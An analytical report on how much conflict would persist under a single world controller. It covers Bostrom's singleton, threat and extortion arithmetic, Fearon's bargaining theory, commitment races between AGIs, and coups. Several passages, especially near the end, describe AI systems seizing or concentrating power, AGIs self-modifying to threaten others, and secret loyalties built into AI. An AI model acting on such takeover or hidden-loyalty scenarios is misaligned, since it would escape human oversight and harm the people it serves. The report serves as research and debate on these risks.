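# Conflict that would remain under a single world controller: factions, aliens and acausal threats

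## What a singleton is and which losses it is meant to prevent

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in the early 2000s. Writers on the long-term future use it when they ask whether intelligent life from Earth will end up under one authority or stay divided among several. A world with several independent powers at the top level, such as today's world of sovereign states, is called multipolar.

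One argument for a singleton is that putting one controller in charge would end the losses caused by rivalry. Rival powers arm against each other, race for territory, fight wars and carry out threats, which uses up or destroys much of what the future could have contained. A controller is whoever or whatever holds the top position: a person, a group, an institution or an AI system. The strength of this argument depends on the remaining loss, meaning the value that conflict would still destroy under one controller. Conflict could continue because rulers face coups and disputed successions, delegates disobey, some settlements may be too far away to govern, and the universe may hold other civilizations.

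### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the top agency can prevent any threats, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

This leaves the form of the agency open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human mind, provided nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows singletons with no government. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency. Another possibility is a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people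 have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. The result is a singleton if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated action at the level of world society.

A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Bostrom says that it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their representatives could control its actions. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

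A world government is therefore one of many types of singleton, and some world governments would not be singletons. A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lie within reach. Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. On Bostrom's account, all of them would be able to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all parties held back or acted together, but no party can bring that about alone.

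### Why the definition cannot settle the question

Under a strict reading of the definition, the remaining loss looks like zero. If a singleton can prevent every threat to its supremacy, then no coup against it ever succeeds, and a world order that broke down in civil war was never a singleton. This is true only by definition, so it doesn't help predict what would happen to an actual ruler.

Anyone asking how much conflict would remain under a single controller cannot start by assuming there would be none, though readers can easily mistake the stipulation for a prediction. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book on machine superintelligence, defines a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. *Paths to singleton* assumes that any established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress similarly powerful agents, and infers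 that singletons are always stable. It uses this inference to conclude that only the fastest path to a singleton matters.

Bostrom's own claim about stability is weaker. He writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", but surveillance, mind control and other security technologies would have to develop in a way that let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. The "might" is in tension with the first of the two powers, the power to prevent threats. The best way to reconcile them is probably to treat that power as something an agency has at a given time and can later lose, so that whether it lasts is an empirical question.

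Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) also objects to the definition taken literally, because some dangers would eliminate any agency whatever it did. One is the heat death of the universe, which would leave no way to process information. Another is the decay of the vacuum to a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. If any such danger is real, no agency can prevent all threats to its existence, so nothing will ever strictly meet the definition. The post defines these dangers as events that no agency could bring about, so the objection doesn't bear on whether conflict would remain.

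For this report, it matters more that the definition's first power covers only dangers to the agency's *own existence and supremacy*. A governor who extorts the merchants of his province, or two sects that massacre each other on a distant moon, may pose no danger to the agency. A singleton may contain many agents with different goals, and it can remain a singleton despite a good deal of violence among them. The controller would have the means to stop the violence, but might lack the knowledge or the will to use them.

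The useful question is therefore about a realistic single controller, such as a ruler, a council or an AI system that has won the top position and holds it with whatever information, loyalty and reach it has.

### Threats, extortion and executed threats

"Threat" has two meanings in this literature. In Bostrom's definition, a threat is any danger, such as vacuum decay. In writing about conflict, a threat is a commitment to make things worse for another party unless that party gives in. From here on, the word has this narrower sense.

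Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give an example of a threat in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice does not. Alice threatens Bob by committing herself to mistreating large numbers of animals unless he hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If Bob gives in, Alice has extorted him, meaning that she has used a threat to extract a concession, and he is worse off than if she had never existed. If Bob refuses, perhaps because Alice misjudged him, and she goes through with it, the result is an executed threat, in which the animals suffer and Alice gains nothing from their suffering.

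Another of the essay's examples is an ordinary bargain. One person cares about recycling and the other about litter, so the first stops littering and the second starts to recycle. Each prefers this deal to never having met the other, whereas Bob would pay Alice only because she has made his alternative worse.

Once Bob has refused, mistreating the animals would only leave Alice worse off, so if Bob understands this, he may treat her threat as a bluff. To make the threat credible, she has to commit herself to carrying it out. In a short summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that future groups could make such commitments by modifying themselves or by entering into binding agreements. He also expects AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove much of the mistrust that prevents trade today. The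 same technology would plausibly also help people make credible threats.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats, because a threatener with the same resources usually gets more leverage by causing a specific harm than by removing a compensating amount of good.

Law offers some protection against this, but not enough. Most legal systems punish threats of violence, and most recognise duress, in which a person enters a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. Yet a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* notes that no legal system so far has drawn a line that excludes value-destroying threats, which may mean that an objective line is very hard to draw. The essay also expresses doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such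 threats, or that it would last. A single controller would not need everyone's acceptance, but it would still have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining.

### How much value executed threats could destroy

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will ever converge on one correct view of what is good, so they hope that groups that disagree can trade. People with fairly conventional values might take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But the same disagreement also enables threats. If Alice is indifferent to what Bob cares about most, she has no reason of her own to avoid harming it.

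A little arithmetic shows how sensitive the outcome is. Let *f* be the share of all resources that goes into executed threats, and let the remaining share, 1 − *f*, produce good things. Count the value of a future with no executed threats as 1. If a unit of resources spent on harm does *k* times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, then

value = (1 − *f*) − *kf*.

When goods and bads weigh equally (*k* = 1) and *f* = 1%, the future's value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. When bads weigh a hundred times as much (*k* = 100) and *f* is still 1%, the value is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty future. Both cases follow a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, which puts the loss at two percentage points in the first case and calls the future "certainly negative" in the second.

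| Share of resources in executed threats | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 |

The value reaches zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*), which is half of all resources if *k* = 1 and just under 1% if *k* = 100. Because the formula is linear in *f*, a one-in-ten chance of a future that spends 10% of its resources on executed threats lowers the expected value as much as the certainty of spending 1%. This supports Forethought's claim that even small risks of executed threats reduce the value of worlds in which many groups bargain.

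The conclusion depends on *k*, which can be large for moral or practical reasons. On some moral views, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Terrible things may also take fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them, and in that case *k* is high even for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally.

The formula assumes that value is linear in resources, which many moral views reject. Some views put a ceiling on value, so that past a certain point more good things add almost nothing. On these views the damage depends on how goods and bads combine. If bads are subtracted from goods before the ceiling is applied, and bads do not weigh very heavily, a small share of executed threats hardly matters, because the net value still reaches the ceiling. Forethought rates a "mostly-great" future, one that captures most of the value achievable,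 as likely in that case, but as unlikely if bads do weigh heavily.

The outlook is worse if we total goods and bads separately, so that no amount of good can cancel a harm. Suppose that goods can add at most 1 to the total and bads can subtract at most 1, and that well under 1% of a large civilization's resources is enough to reach either limit. A future that spends 99% of its resources well and 1% on carrying out threats then scores 1 − 1 = 0. If bads can subtract more than goods can add, or can subtract without limit, the total is probably negative.

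On views that set no upper limit on value, executed threats do great damage if bads weigh heavily and modest damage if they do not. Even in the milder case, Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure of reaching a mostly-great future, mainly because groups that each want as many resources as possible have little to gain by trading with one another, a problem largely separate from threats.

So most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and they conclude that preventing such threats is worth a real sacrifice. They do not estimate *f*. The 1% is a supposition, and they say they have not looked into the subject closely. They add that there is very little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely. The argument shows that a small amount of this kind of conflict could matter enormously, but it gives no reason to expect 1% rather than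 a millionth of that.

The formula also leaves out successful extortion. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and Forethought points out that they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

### The case for one controller

Only someone with enough independent power can carry out a threat like Alice's. An authority that could stop her would protect both the animals and Bob's resources, since he would have no reason to pay. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentration of power among the obstacles to a good future, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. They do not conclude that the world should have a single controller, but other writers have argued for one more directly.

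Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. The first is arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction and are expensive even when no war follows. He also fears a race to colonize space that would use up the resources it was meant to secure. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts this outcome without a singleton. Another danger is that one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Finally, evolutionary pressures might push the population towards a dystopia that nobody chose, unless some agency deliberately changed which traits succeed.

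Not all of these are losses to conflict. Evolutionary drift could ruin a future in which no one fought anyone, so anything a singleton saved by preventing it should be counted separately. The problem of the decisive lead fits even less well, because the group with the lead might itself become the singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly, which is a reason to prefer some singletons over others.

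He also acknowledges the benefits of rivalry. When a state stagnates today, it may fall behind its competitors, its people can emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and reformers can use more successful societies as a model. None of these correctives would exist under a bad singleton.

A newer version of the case starts from the prospect of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that obeys whoever controls it. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay, compares a single controller with a world in which many people or states hold AI that can invent new weapons and build still stronger AI. It argues that past balances of power are a poor guide, because no earlier kind of power could create new kinds so quickly. When every player's capabilities keep changing, no balance has time to settle, and whoever strikes first may win outright. Preventing this without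 a central authority would require either that defence beat attack for every weapon anyone might invent, or surveillance close enough to catch each dangerous project early. Whoever ran that surveillance would hold the concentrated power that the arrangement was supposed to avoid. The essay grants that mutual deterrence might keep the peace through a transitional period, but expects that an accident or a defection would eventually end it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also starts from weapons that favour attack, and proposes that ordinary people keep using advanced AI, for medical research among other things, under central controls that block dangerous applications.

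The 2026 essay also argues that competition for power corrupts rulers, while secure power does the opposite. It attributes most cruelty by past rulers to fear of being overthrown, greed, or bad information. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence, it argues, would have no reason for fear or greed and could get better information. The essay puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such person at 90–99%, and the risk of a very bad one at 1–10%, but stresses that these are one person's guesses. It prefers a slowdown or pause in AI development, if the world could get one, and calls a single ruler at most the best of bad options.

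Critics have disputed both halves of this argument. In the companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, his opponent denies that weapons of mass destruction are steadily becoming easier to make. He notes that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and that powerful countries could always kill on a vast scale. He expects the world's defences against self-replicating weapons, such as engineered germs, to improve along with the weapons. Another participant doubts the psychological claim, because comfort may lead to complacency and a ruler who never meets resistance has little reason to grow wiser.

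The arithmetic of executed threats also applies to the ruler. If *f* is the probability that the controller is a sadist who devotes everything to harm, the expected value is again (1 − *f*) − *kf*. For anyone who sets *k* at 100, a 1% chance of such a ruler would cancel the expected value of the future, as a 1% share of executed threats would. Such a ruler would be worse than most of the bad outcomes the essay is concerned with, but anyone who favours a single controller because bads weigh so heavily still has to be very sure of that controller.

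Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, could be harmful and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could be too. Such losses count against the project as a whole, but they are not part of the remaining loss because they occur before the controller is in place.

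## Why capable agents fight, and which causes one controller removes

War destroys things both sides want. If two rulers could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome now and save the lives, cities and money they would lose by fighting. The same goes for feuds, strikes and threats that are carried out. An explanation of a fight therefore has to include both the parties' conflicting interests and what stopped them from making a deal they would both have preferred.

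*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that the lack of an authority above states explains why they are free to fight, but not why they would choose something so wasteful. This challenges a familiar view in international relations, that wars occur because no such authority exists to prevent them. The singleton argument often relies on the same view. To know what one controller would change, we have to know what kept the parties from making a deal instead of fighting.

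### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves B with between 0.3 and 0.5, so both prefer it to war.

In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the total cost of the war. Fearon shows that such a range exists if fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. It exists even if A is far stronger than B or wants the prize far more.

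Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of what is at stake. If the prize is control of the long-term future, even a terrible war might destroy only a tiny fraction of its value, and the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war would be very narrow. A narrow range doesn't cause a war, but other factors can eliminate it more easily.

### Private information and bluffing

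Each side has to know roughly where the range lies. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.5, A will hold out for 0.65 of the prize and B for 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole. Fearon argues that fully rational parties could disagree this way only if each had information the other lacked. They could then share that information, so the obstacle to a settlement is whatever keeps them from sharing it.

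The obstacle is that both sides gain by misleading each other. Suppose A makes a final demand without knowing whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would accept a demand of 0.7 in either case, but would accept 0.9 only if its costs were high. Otherwise it would fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks high costs are 60% likely, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than 0.7, so a rational A accepts a 40% risk of war. B would say its costs were low whether or not this was true, so A would learn nothing from the claim. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker B would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, and such acts can themselves start a war.

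Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914, when German leaders took Russian warnings over Serbia for bluster. In 1904 Japan's leaders had good reason to think that their army was stronger than Russia assumed. They could not just say so, because the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how they planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

If a controller disarmed its subjects, they would have no reason to guess who would win a war between them, but they would still bluff. Fearon notes that economists explain costly lawsuits in the same way. Litigants who know different things about the strength of a case go to trial when a settlement would have been cheaper. Because a court decides the dispute, they lose legal fees rather than lives. The controller's own dealings with its subjects would change less. A ruler who taxes a province without knowing how much it will tolerate is in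 A's position, and may rationally accept some risk of revolt.

### Deals that one side would later break

The parties may agree on everything and still fight because one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal, which is called a commitment problem. In Fearon's simplest case, two gunslingers each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can believe the other's promise of peace unless there is an effective sheriff. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

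States face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if B did, and war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.10 of the prize. A will then hold back only if it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A gets 0.55 or less. Both would still prefer some peaceful splits to war, but under any split at least one of them would gain from a surprise attack.

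A coming shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A's chance of beating B in a war will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.8 next year and stay there, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. This year is then worth a tenth of the total prize. Suppose also that B loses a tenth of whatever is still at stake if war breaks out. From next year A can take 0.9 and leave B with 0.1, which B will accept because fighting would bring no more. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 from peace, compared with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from attacking now. A would promise to take less later, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. With these numbers, a rise from 0.6 to 0.68 would be enough to make B attack.

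B fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack and knows what A wants. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts it would have produced the war without the misjudged warnings. Territory creates a similar problem when it is a source of power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

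A single controller makes the clearest difference here because it can punish subjects who break deals, prevent surprise attacks, and keep any one subject from becoming strong enough to escape an agreement.

### Prizes that cannot be divided, and parties that want to do harm

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to split. Fearon accepts that this could in principle close the range, but thinks it rarely does, because the parties can compensate the loser with money or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the range isn't empty even when the prize is indivisible. In the running example, a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, more than either could expect from war. But the loser of the draw may not accept the result, so the problem becomes one of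 commitment. A controller can enforce a lottery between two towns, but has more trouble enforcing one for its own position, since the loser may be the person in charge of enforcement.

Fearon's model also assumes that neither side gains from the fighting itself. If A valued the harm that war does to B at 0.3 and lost 0.1 itself, it would gain a net 0.2 from fighting. A would then demand at least 0.8, while B would concede at most 0.7, so they could not reach a deal even if they were honest and trusted each other. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) allow for this case when they apply Fearon's puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. They warn that a conflict that is a loss by human standards might not be a loss by the standards of the systems fighting it.

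Something similar happens when rulers enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, a possibility that Fearon considers important but sets aside. A controller can restrain subjects who hate one another. But if the controller itself enjoys cruelty, or never suffers its consequences, putting it in charge removes whatever restraint its rivals had imposed on it.

### Commitment races

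Better ways of making binding promises can remedy a commitment problem, but binding oneself can also start a fight. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that look only at the expected consequences of their choices and ignore how the options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other has just done the same, in which case they crash.

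In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, each makes a demand that it considers fair and the other considers bullying, and they are locked into war. They fight because they bound themselves before they knew enough about each other, whereas Fearon's states fight because they cannot bind themselves at all.

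Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to rewrite themselves and foresee the trouble are likely to commit while they still know too little. All of them would gain if everyone waited, but each gains by committing early. He admits that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but expects AGI to differ because changing a program makes drastic, believable commitments easy, and because some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against. He describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

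A controller could refuse to recognise such commitments among its subjects, or require a waiting period in which the parties compare their commitments and withdraw those that conflict. With no close rivals, it would also have less reason to rush into commitments of its own. But if it won control after such a race, it may still be bound by the commitments it made during it. It might also commit itself early against outsiders it has not yet met.

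### What makes extortion pay

Extortion needs separate treatment because the extorter creates the dispute. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. The threat is promising for Alice because the harm is cheap for her and, if Bob believes she will press the button, paying costs him far less than refusing. It would be less promising if Bob cared less about the money, or if Alice could not show that she was committed to carrying it out.

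If Bob can retaliate with a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to use it if she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. The essay suggests that legal punishment, which works the same way, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today.

Reputation can help either party. Carrying out a threat makes an extorter more frightening, which is useful to a mafia boss, but it may also drive away potential trading partners. A victim who pays invites further demands, so giving in to a $1,000 demand may cost much more than $1,000. According to the essay, reputation probably hurts extorters more often than it helps them, though this is far from clear.

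A controller with a working police force can heavily punish any subject who harms others to extort them, but it faces no such punishment itself. It can harm its subjects with little effort, and they have good reason to believe it will. Its subjects will usually give way, so it may rarely need to carry out a threat, but a great deal of extortion would still succeed. In dealings with outsiders, the controller can still make threats and be threatened.

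### The enforcer has no enforcer

Every remedy so far has relied on someone outside the dispute. The controller can hold two merchants to a contract because it is stronger than both and would lose little by punishing either. When the controller is itself a party to a dispute, no outsider is left to enforce an agreement.

A ruler who depends on a general may promise him wealth and safety in return for loyalty. If the ruler later becomes secure enough to manage without the general, no court can make him keep the promise. A general who foresees this is in the same position as B in the example of shifting power, and does best to act while he is still strong. This can lead to a coup even when both men would have preferred the original bargain. The ruler cannot rely on the general's promises either, because he would need other armed men to punish the general for breaking them, and would then depend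 on those men.

A controller could try to make its promises credible by giving a court or council the power to enforce them. This works only if the controller cannot take that power back. The more such power the court or council has, the less the arrangement resembles a single decision-maker, and the more its parts relate to each other as states do. Reputation can also help, because a ruler who cheats one general will find the next harder to recruit. It helps least when the stakes are highest, because a ruler who can become permanently secure by cheating once has little further need for a good reputation.

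The same problem is clearer with outsiders. A controller that meets an alien civilization, for example, shares no authority with it, and Fearon's two main obstacles, private information and weak commitments, fully apply again.

### Could advanced AI remove these causes without a controller?

If hidden information and unreliable promises cause the fighting, better technology might solve both problems. AI systems could let others inspect their programs and could build their promises into the code. Di Giovanni and Clifton study how such transparency could overcome private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, where the parties can make disclosure conditional. A party in Japan's position in 1904 might then reveal its strength only to an opponent that had verifiably bound itself not to exploit the details. Independent powers could find the bargaining range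 and stay inside it without a single controller.

This is a serious objection to the case for a singleton, but the technology is not yet ready for practical use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes mutual transparency between programs as an idea that had yet to find practical applications. One difficulty is verifying that a rival actually runs the program it hands over for inspection. The powers might also have to settle the most important deals before they had the tools to make them reliable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will make people much better at coordinating, but says that agreements to share power may be feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. Verification also would not resolve a conflict with a party that wanted to do harm.

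The larger problem is that these tools, like the iron-clad contracts MacAskill expects, would make threats believable as well as promises. Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit "dual-use" and point out that ransomware would work better if the hacker could guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. Their historical example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which would ensure a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer order one. It made retaliation more credible but left little chance to correct a mistake once it was triggered. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, make the same point about an AI that rewrites its own goals. If it came to want to keep its word, and let others see that it did, it could become better at cooperating and resisting blackmail,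 but also at threatening and blackmailing others.

It's unclear whether the ability to make verifiable commitments would help targets or threateners more. A target could commit never to pay, and a threatener who saw this would have no reason to make the threat. But a threatener could equally well commit first to carrying out the threat, and a target who saw that would pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both sides can simulate each other perfectly.

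Reliable commitments would probably do more to prevent wars between independent powers than to prevent threats between them. The argument for one controller would then depend less on ending war and more on suppressing extortion. The same tools could also help a controller make believable promises to its generals and to outsiders, so they might reduce the loss from conflict that remains under one controller as well as the loss in a multipolar world. If they came only after one party had taken control, that party would have to choose to bind itself when nobody else could force it to.

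## Coups and disloyal subordinates under a human ruler

A ruler has to make promises to generals because he can't govern without them. He can't collect taxes, guard armouries and arrest his enemies by himself, so he relies on other people, who may refuse his orders, pretend to carry them out, or band together and replace him. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when you can't fully monitor them.

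Nikita Khrushchev's subordinates in the Soviet Union cheated him and later removed him. A regional party chief assured him that his region could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals in the attempt that he crippled production for years. Seth Herd retells the episode in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* to show how badly informed dictators can be. In 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev.

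A human who controlled the whole world would be in a similar position. No foreign army could invade, but ruling a planet takes more delegates than ruling a country.

### Controlling the masses and sharing power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), separates two problems that every dictator faces. The first is controlling the population he shuts out of power. Few dictators have the resources to do this alone, so most govern with generals, party officials and traditional elites. The second is sharing power with these allies, any of whom may turn on him. No higher authority can enforce agreements between the dictator and his allies, and any of them may resort to violence.

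Svolik collected data on all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
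| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Insiders removed most of the leaders who fell, even when he excludes those who lasted less than a year, so the result doesn't depend on inexperienced rulers who never had a firm hold on power.

The sample leaves out leaders who died naturally in office, lost an election or handed over power by an established procedure. Only about two thirds of all dictators in the period lost power by nonconstitutional means, so insiders removed somewhat under half of the total. The categories also don't show how much one cause may depend on another. Insiders may act because protests are already under way, and protests may succeed because soldiers have stopped shooting.

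These averages probably overstate the danger to a ruler who has already crushed his rivals. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies could still remove them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that no ally can credibly threaten them. A contested autocrat can become established in small steps. He breaks an agreement, perhaps by putting his own man in charge of the police, and his allies hesitate to rebel because they aren't sure of winning. After several such steps, they no longer have the means to rebel. Svolik expects few dictators to manage this, but those who do tend to last, and their allies seldom remove them. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, a foreign invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

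A singleton under one person would be an established autocracy on a world scale. Its ruler would have much less to fear from his allies than the 68% suggests, but he would also find it very hard to make a credible promise to share power with them. Councils and ruling parties can ease mistrust between a dictator and his allies, because regular meetings under fixed rules let everyone see what the leader is doing, which makes a coup over a misunderstanding less likely. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that sharing power through institutions works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel if the leader breaks the rules. A ruler who makes rebellion impossible therefore also frees himself from his promises to his allies. Svolik uses the same idea to explain why collective leadership in China constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao,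 who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose personal following no colleague could match.

Giving allies a share of power makes it easier for them to seize the rest. The political scientist Jack Paine calculates, from data on African ethnic groups since 1945, that groups with cabinet posts or similar positions were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. Insiders can prepare unnoticed and win within hours. Excluding them is also risky, because rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle, as Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) explain in a review of recent research.

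### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler's most dangerous subordinates are the ones with weapons. Suppose he fears an uprising that would take 10,000 soldiers to put down. If he keeps only 2,000, the crowd may overwhelm them. If he recruits 10,000 and stations them near the capital, he is safe from the crowd, but his few hundred palace guards cannot protect him if the soldiers turn on him. He could raise another force large enough to stop the army, but its commander could then remove him as well.

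*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) starts from the familiar reasoning that armed forces strong enough to protect the state are also strong enough to threaten it. Soldiers can benefit from this position without staging a coup. Svolik notes that once a ruler can't do without them, they can demand money, privileges and influence over policy. After the Honduran army helped bring President Ramón Villeda Morales to power in the 1950s, it won complete control over its own budget and leadership posts. In such bargaining, each side deliberately uses the risk of a military takeover as leverage, and a miscalculation can end in a coup that neither wanted. Some of the army's demands amount to extortion in the sense used here, though a ruler who would have fallen without the army is still better off for having one.

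Rulers have several defences, all with drawbacks. They can keep the army weak. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who became president of Tunisia by ousting his predecessor in 1987, kept his forces small and underequipped, but a weak army is less useful against a mass uprising. Rulers can also set up rival security services that watch one another, but these duplicate each other's work, have reason to withhold information, and may fight each other in a crisis.

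A ruler can purge dangerous officers, as Iraq's Baath party did with its military accomplices immediately after taking power in 1968. But a purge also removes experience, and officers who expect to be next have a strong reason to strike first. A gentler method is to promote loyal people over able ones. According to Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, some dictators build personally loyal armies, while others prefer professional ones, which are better at putting down threats from outside the regime.

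A ruler can lose his army without a coup, as Nicolae Ceauşescu did in Romania in 1989. After riots in Timişoara, his government called a rally in Bucharest at which he meant to condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. As the protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested Ceauşescu, and after a summary military trial they executed him and his wife.

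Svolik treats this as a popular uprising, but the crowd won because the army stopped obeying. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that dictators have to worry about this form of disloyalty as well as coups. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers may have little reason to take risks for the ruler. On this view, the 32 uprisings in Svolik's data don't cleanly measure the danger from the masses, since some may have succeeded because the people the ruler was paying to protect him did nothing.

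McMahon and Slantchev argue that strong external threats make armies more loyal, because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the state's enemy themselves. A single world controller would have no foreign enemies, so his army would lose this reason for loyalty. He would also lose one of the main reasons to keep a large army. Whether he ended up safer would depend mostly on how much force he still needed against his own population.

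### What AI changes

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, says in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country today needs many willing people, which limits what they can attempt. She expects AI to remove this limit once it can do most human work. A small group could then carry out plans that most people would find abhorrent, because it would no longer need their help. Soldiers stopped shooting at protesters in Bucharest in 1989, which machines built to obey would not have done.

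In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analyse how a small group could use AI to seize power. They focus on AI workforces loyal to one person, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

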